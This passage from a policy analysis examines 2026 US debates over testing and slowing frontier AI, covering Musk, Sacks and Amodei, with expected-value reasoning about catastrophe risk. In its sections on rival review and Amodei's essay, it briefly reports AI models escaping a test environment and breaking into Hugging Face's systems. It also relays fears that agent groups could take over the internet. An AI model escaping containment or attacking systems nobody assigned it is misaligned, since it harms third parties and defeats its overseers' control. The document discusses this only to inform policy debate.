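*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyberattack and defence abilities. The order again rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

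BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found two notable changes from the May draft. The order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks had secured the shorter window and pushed for the ban on licensing, although the May draft already contained that ban.

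Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He asked for a specific change and supported the order once he got it, as we would expect if his real objection was delay. The change also makes delay a poor reason for anyone to oppose the signed version.

For a person worried about extinction, the larger weakness of both versions is their narrow scope. A test of hacking ability could reveal one route to catastrophe, but the order provides no comparable test for help with biological weapons or for a model's tendency to escape human control. The order's effect on the total risk may be tiny, but its costs were small too. By the earlier formula, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $440 billion at the full value of V and $4.4 billion at a hundredth of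 that value.

### Would delay have handed the lead to China?

Sacks told Trump that government reviews would slow American companies and could lose them the race with China. Officials who favoured the order argued that, without reviews, China could turn the new models against the United States.

Losing a lead raises p(doom) only if whoever takes it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose American developers have a five-in-six chance of being the first to build an AI capable of causing one, and the risk is 14% if they are. Otherwise, a less careful Chinese developer builds one first and the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then 15%.

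A rule that cut the American risk by a tenth, to 12.6%, but slowed American companies down would still lower the overall risk unless the chance that China gets there first rose from 17% to more than 32%. If the rule cut the American risk by only a hundredth, it would do net harm once that chance passed 18.6%. The China argument is therefore strongest against weak rules that cause long delays. The testing order was weak, so a rise of two percentage points in China's chances might have cancelled its benefit.

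How likely that was depends on the size of the American lead over China. In June 2025, Sacks said China was three to six months behind (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). A year later, he estimated the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If every American company had used the full 90 days and delayed its releases by that long, the lead would have shrunk to his 2025 estimate of three to six months. A 30-day delay would have left a lead of at least five months.

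Those are worst cases. The window applied to release, so a company could keep using the model internally and building its successor while the government examined it. If it did, the delays would not add up from one model to the next. Companies could also have skipped the review if a Chinese rival came close. Later releases would still have delayed revenue and user feedback. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day delay is a real disadvantage in a fast race, and they question whether the government had enough staff to test every model on time. Still, it is hard to see how a voluntary window would have made the United States lose a lead of six months or more.

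The argument also holds only if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. Musk is badly placed to assume this, because the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade. If the two are equally careless, the risk of extinction is the same whichever is ahead.

Rivals can also ease a race by agreement. WIRED reported that Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with China, and that those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy. By that account, blocking the American order also delayed an attempt to slow both sides.

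### Would voluntary testing have become mandatory?

Sacks also argued that the scheme would not stay voluntary. Companies might come to feel they needed the government's approval, which would amount to licensing in practice, or a later administration might make the reviews compulsory. Officials replied that the order would not bind future administrations. A president who wanted compulsory testing could try to impose it whether or not Trump had signed the order.

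That reply is too hasty, because an existing programme has staff, tests and established practices that a later government can build on. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that a voluntary scheme can become a template for a mandatory one. Sacks could therefore reasonably think that the order made mandatory testing more likely.

But someone with a 10–20% estimate has to ask whether compulsory testing would be bad. Suppose that voluntary testing lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, that compulsory testing would lower it by 0.5, and that there is a 30% chance the voluntary scheme becomes compulsory. The expected reduction is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185 points, almost four times the reduction from voluntary testing alone. Most of it comes from the slippery slope, the chance that testing becomes compulsory. If compulsory testing would instead raise the risk by 0.5 points, the order would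 raise the expected risk by 0.115 points and would be worth opposing.

The concern that voluntary testing could become compulsory counts against the order only if compulsory testing is harmful or too expensive, which opponents must first show. Compulsory testing appears to fix the main defect of a voluntary scheme, which is that the least careful developers can stay out.

The strongest objection to federal testing is the risk of abuse, because a government that can block a release can use that power to punish critics or protect friends. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute supported the signed order overall. But Londoño warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the order against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the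 administration.

The government was already using that kind of power without an order. Kahn cites press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI's almost equally capable GPT-5.5 did not face the same scrutiny. Published rules might restrain such favouritism. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that, without an orderly process, a serious AI-enabled attack would probably lead to a hurried and much harsher one; opponents of licensing would then have helped cause the outcome they feared.

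The slippery-slope argument would be especially awkward for Musk, because he endorsed SB 1047, which made testing compulsory. He could still support that bill and fear licensing, since the bill had developers run their own tests and let the state sue them afterwards, whereas licensing requires an official's permission in advance. That would be a reason to reject a licensing law, but only a weak reason to reject a voluntary programme that expressly ruled licensing out.

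### Ted Cruz and the American killer robots

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the committee that oversees the AI industry. TMZ reported that he repeated Musk's 10–20% figure on the television show The View in September 2026 and said his reaction had been "Holy crap". He gave no estimate of his own, so he is inconsistent only if he believes Musk's.

His first response to the number, on his podcast in 2025, was about China. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (quoted in GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*). He used the line again in September 2026, according to a critic's reply, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026).

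The line fails as an answer to a risk of annihilation, because being killed by an American machine is no better than being killed by a Chinese one. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who works on AI safety, told the Houston Chronicle that if either country's AI led to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat". Cruz's fuller reason makes more sense. He says that the winner's values will shape AI and that China would use it for surveillance and control, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. That matters a great deal in the 80–90% of cases where humanity survives, but it does not justify neglecting the rest unless the safety rule in question would make America lose the race.

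He used the race with China to argue for mostly deregulatory policies. He proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask regulators for exceptions to existing rules. He also wanted to stop states from regulating AI, saying the country could not beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states", according to a transcript on PolitiQuote. That argument supports a single national standard, which could be strict.

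By September 2026 Cruz said he was "working with" the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (quoted by Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Those threats come from people misusing AI, which is only part of what Musk's estimate covers. A Senate draft that month went further. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Someone could accept Musk's estimate, oppose state laws and support such a bill without contradiction. But by 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a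 bill before the election.

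## Review by rivals and the call to slow down, July to December 2026

In July 2026, while officials argued over whether the government should test AI models, Musk proposed that AI companies test each other's. In September, he endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Both positions are consistent with seeing a 10–20% chance of catastrophe, but they don't establish which laws he would accept.

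### Testing by competitors

*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Musk's plan for the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Each company would give its competitors a week or two with a new model before releasing it. The government would act only if a company flagged a problem that nobody was working to fix. Musk wanted this to start "immediately".

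Musk kept officials out of the ordinary review because he thought they would struggle to judge a model without "a deep technical understanding" or experience of building one. Many do lack that knowledge, but a government can hire people who have it. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, needs licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose staff did not design its rockets. He has often complained that the agency is slow, which is a more serious objection than ignorance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed an AI agency modelled on the FAA, with the power to test models and block releases.

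In practice, staffing limits government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the centre's staff and tools. But the institute counted only about five frontier labs, and thought that with so few, the government might work faster than a new industry of private assessors.

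Musk's plan also needs the expertise he says officials lack. If one company says a rival's model is dangerous and the rival disagrees, the government has to decide who is right. That decision is at least as hard as testing the model, and officials would have less time to make it.

### Would rivals keep each other honest?

Musk said that "competitors can keep each other honest". They have some reason to, because a company gains if a rival has to delay a product, and a disaster at one company could bring public anger and harsh laws on all of them.

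The same motives could distort the review. A company might exaggerate a fault to delay a rival, or keep quiet about one because that rival will soon review its own model. Two weeks with an unreleased model would also show competitors what it can do and let them collect its answers to train their own models. xAI, now part of SpaceX, went to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data, so it is surprising that Musk would give its competitors access to an unreleased model. He may think private access under contract is safer than publication.

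Expertise is only one of the things a review needs. The chance that it leads to a dangerous flaw being fixed is roughly

d × r × a

where d is the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw, r is the chance that the reviewer then reports it, and a is the chance that someone acts on the report. Suppose a rival finds 80% of flaws, reports half of them, and gets action on half of those reports. It fixes 20% of flaws. A less expert government team that finds 50%, reports 95% and gets action on 80% fixes 38%. These numbers are invented, but Musk's argument concerns only d.

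Outside evaluators could combine expertise with fewer conflicts of interest, as could a body like FINRA, which the securities industry funds to police American stockbrokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a similar body for AI, and Amodei supported the idea in August. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Sam Altman was also open to mandatory testing but said the "right version matters a lot".

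A review just before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This happened during an internal evaluation, before rivals would have had access under Musk's plan. Musk recorded the interview before the disclosure.

Companies could have begun sharing more without a law requiring it. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though they do not show each other unreleased models. As of July, xAI was not a member.

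### "Default legal"

On 1 September Musk spoke by video to a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the United States was urging other governments to avoid new AI rules and oversight bodies. Musk said that European policy "inhibits progress". According to a summary of the recording relayed in *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), he wanted new technologies to be "default legal" instead of "default illegal" and argued that heavy regulation favours established companies over startups. The Korean news report *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (정, 2026) explains the "default legal" principle as allowing a technology first and regulating it once problems arise.

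Waiting for problems to appear before regulating works well for most technologies and avoids bans on things that turn out to be harmless. If a delivery robot keeps blocking pavements, for example, a city can watch what happens and write a rule. But this approach depends on people surviving the first serious problem, and they might not survive the catastrophe to which Musk assigns a 10–20% chance.

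He could defend both views by making an exception for catastrophic risks. He made one in practice when he endorsed SB 1047, which required precautions before any harm occurred. Neither account of the speech mentions such an exception. According to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, Hassabis urged governments at the same meeting to set up safety testing for AI, so a speaker there could praise AI's benefits and still ask for tests.

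### "Dario is right"

Eleven days later Amodei published an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

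Amodei used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing improvements in models' capabilities without stopping training. Companies would use the time to make their models safer, and outsiders would check that they had. About an hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that he added that AI as capable as humans is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Altman and Hassabis expressed support the same day.

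Musk's three words could cover anything from the diagnosis to a programme of new law.

| What the essay said | What governments would do | What Musk had said earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are advancing too fast for safety work | Nothing | He had warned about AI for years |
| Outside evaluators should work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Require this of every frontier company | Rivals should do the reviewing |
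| Companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Support coordination that is legally difficult | Companies should hold regular safety calls |
| Democracies should seek agreement with authoritarian states | Negotiate and check compliance | Washington has no authority over Chinese companies |

The evaluators are the biggest change from Musk's July plan. They would look at how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for a law, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed that line as support for the argument that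 a long report is not necessarily complete.

Musk has not said which parts of the essay he accepts. If he meant only that AI is moving too fast, his post is consistent with everything he said at the G20. If he meant the whole essay, he endorsed mandatory outside evaluators less than two weeks after telling ministers to regulate only when problems appear, though the essay may have changed his mind.

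### The 2023 letter and Musk's interests

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, they said, governments should impose a moratorium. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) overlooks this letter and describes Musk as having "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

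Musk registered his own AI company that same month. A six-month pause on training models beyond GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI while hardly affecting a company with no model. But he might also have signed sincerely, hoping for a pause while preparing for a race. Amodei now says that a pause "made little sense" then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models.

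Musk's interests in 2026 are harder to infer because SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A slowdown that let others catch up with the leading models would help SpaceX compete, but SpaceX could lose business if Anthropic trained less. Musk's post is weak evidence of his motives because it committed SpaceX to nothing.

### Sacks's answer

David Sacks, who had fought the May testing order, replied late that Saturday. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that because they were the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also told the companies to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". He told them to stop demanding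 an approval process that would replace product liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline them. He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Two days after the essay, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him as saying "I think this is becoming a panic". Someone who thinks the fear is a panic does not put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%. Sacks can oppose approval rules because he thinks the danger is small. Musk cannot rely on Sacks's conclusion without showing that it follows from a 15% risk.

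Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). In a long slowdown, though, the company that slows bears the whole commercial cost, while most of the safety benefit goes to everyone else, and competitors may build the dangerous system anyway. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September therefore asked the labs to negotiate a joint agreement that third parties could verify, and said that this was no substitute for government action.

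On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sacks might take this as confirmation that the call was insincere, but we would also expect it if no company could slow down alone. The figure is consistent with both explanations, though it shows that the essay had not produced a visible slowdown by then.

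His worry about a cartel is reasonable, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can raise prices, and pacing is a similar agreement. But the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a joint project, so a narrow agreement on safety might not need a general waiver. The agreement could also cover only training speed, not prices. Musk's own plan has the same legal problem if it lets competitors delay each other's releases.

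### What liability cannot reach

Product liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would have to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If removing the danger would cost $50 billion, society should want the work done, but a company that considers only its own losses would refuse.

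If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to sue, so a company's expected payment for that outcome is zero. Executives have some reason to be careful because they do not want to die, but liability does not add to that incentive. Lawmakers could make liability a stronger deterrent to smaller disasters by requiring insurance or allowing heavy damages after a near miss. Liability for ordinary cyberattacks might also lead companies to adopt safeguards that happen to prevent something worse.

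Constantin presents Europe as having made the same choice as Sacks, because from 9 December the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means victims need not prove that the maker was careless. But the EU's AI Act also imposes safety duties on the most advanced models, so the EU combines liability with rules that apply before any harm. Sacks fairly objects to an approval process that would shield companies from lawsuits, but lawmakers can prevent that by specifying that approval is no defence.

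### The capture argument

Sacks renewed his charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic in August. He mocked the idea of an AI agency as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. The R Street Institute argues more generally that regulating AI risk carries a big risk of regulatory capture. Capture is a common failing of regulation, and Anthropic's position makes suspicion natural. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But he differed from Sacks on the remedy, doubting that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

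Amodei replied that the details matter. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and the federal tests Anthropic supported would be stricter for the most capable models than for the rest. He said Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would hold back the best models without constraining those catching up.

These exemptions show that safety rules don't have to crush small companies. They are less help to a company just above a threshold, and lobbyists can get thresholds changed later.

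Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation for the call to slow down. A company trying to capture regulation wants rules that burden its rivals more than itself, whereas a limit on the most advanced models burdens the leader most. That reasoning fails if everyone has to slow down equally, because the leader then keeps its lead. In August Amodei said pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but in September he said it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant in September that no frontier lab would lose ground to another. Either way, who gains would depend on the terms of the law.

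A captured rule can still reduce the risk, so capture mainly adds to C, the cost side of the earlier test. If weaker competition cost the public $500 billion, a rule would have to remove about 0.011 percentage points of risk to break even at the full value of V, or 1.1 points at a hundredth of it. At the lower value, someone with a 15% estimate could reject a weak rule because of capture, but not every rule.

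### Could regulation concentrate power?

"Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," Sacks wrote in August; "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." This argument matters more to someone who fears an AI catastrophe than the complaint about competition does. A government or company that controlled the only advanced AI might use it to seize lasting power, which some people would count as a catastrophe. A rule that made such a seizure more likely could raise p₁, the risk with the rule in place.

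Spreading AI widely has dangers too. Suppose five companies each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. It is about 26% with ten companies and about 6% with two. A law that reduced five companies to two would lower the risk of an accident by about eight percentage points. It would do net harm only if it raised the chance of an equally bad abuse of power by more than that. Real companies use similar methods and may share flaws, so their number probably matters less than in this calculation.

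Amodei argues that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because training and running the best models takes so much computing power. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, helps only partly, since users still need chips. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can protect the weak from the strong. Good institutions can do this, but governments also abuse power and have their own reasons to want powerful AI.

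The LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, by Maxwell Tabarrok, treats government control as a danger in its own right. Kokotajlo, whose estimate is far higher than Musk's, objected that supporters of regulation already know about government failure and regulatory capture but think the danger from AI is worse. To change their minds, an opponent has to show that a particular law would give someone dangerous control. A licence that only one company can obtain might do that, but it is difficult to see how outside audits of several companies would.

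### The Accord and the November plan

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Whether SpaceX admits such evaluators would be a useful test of its conduct, given xAI's failing grade on safety. Admitting them would also go further than Musk's July plan, because the evaluators would not be competitors. But the Accord is voluntary, and evaluators with no power to stop anything can do little if a company ignores their findings.

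Amodei published an outline of the law he wanted on 30 November, and it met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

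He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also rejected comparing AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. On that view, a p(doom) estimate is partly a forecast of what people will do about the danger.

Amodei's waiting period could delay AI development more than the testing order would have. The order would have let a company keep using a model internally while officials examined it, but his rule would delay the internal use that speeds up work on the next model. Three such waits would add up to six to nine months, which equals Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China. The actual delay could be shorter, since other research could continue in the meantime. Amodei had warned in September that democracies could not slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese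 projects pull ahead.

It is unclear whether Musk supports Amodei's plan, which would require precautions before any disaster. To back it, he would have to give up "default legal" for the most advanced models, as he did when he endorsed SB 1047.
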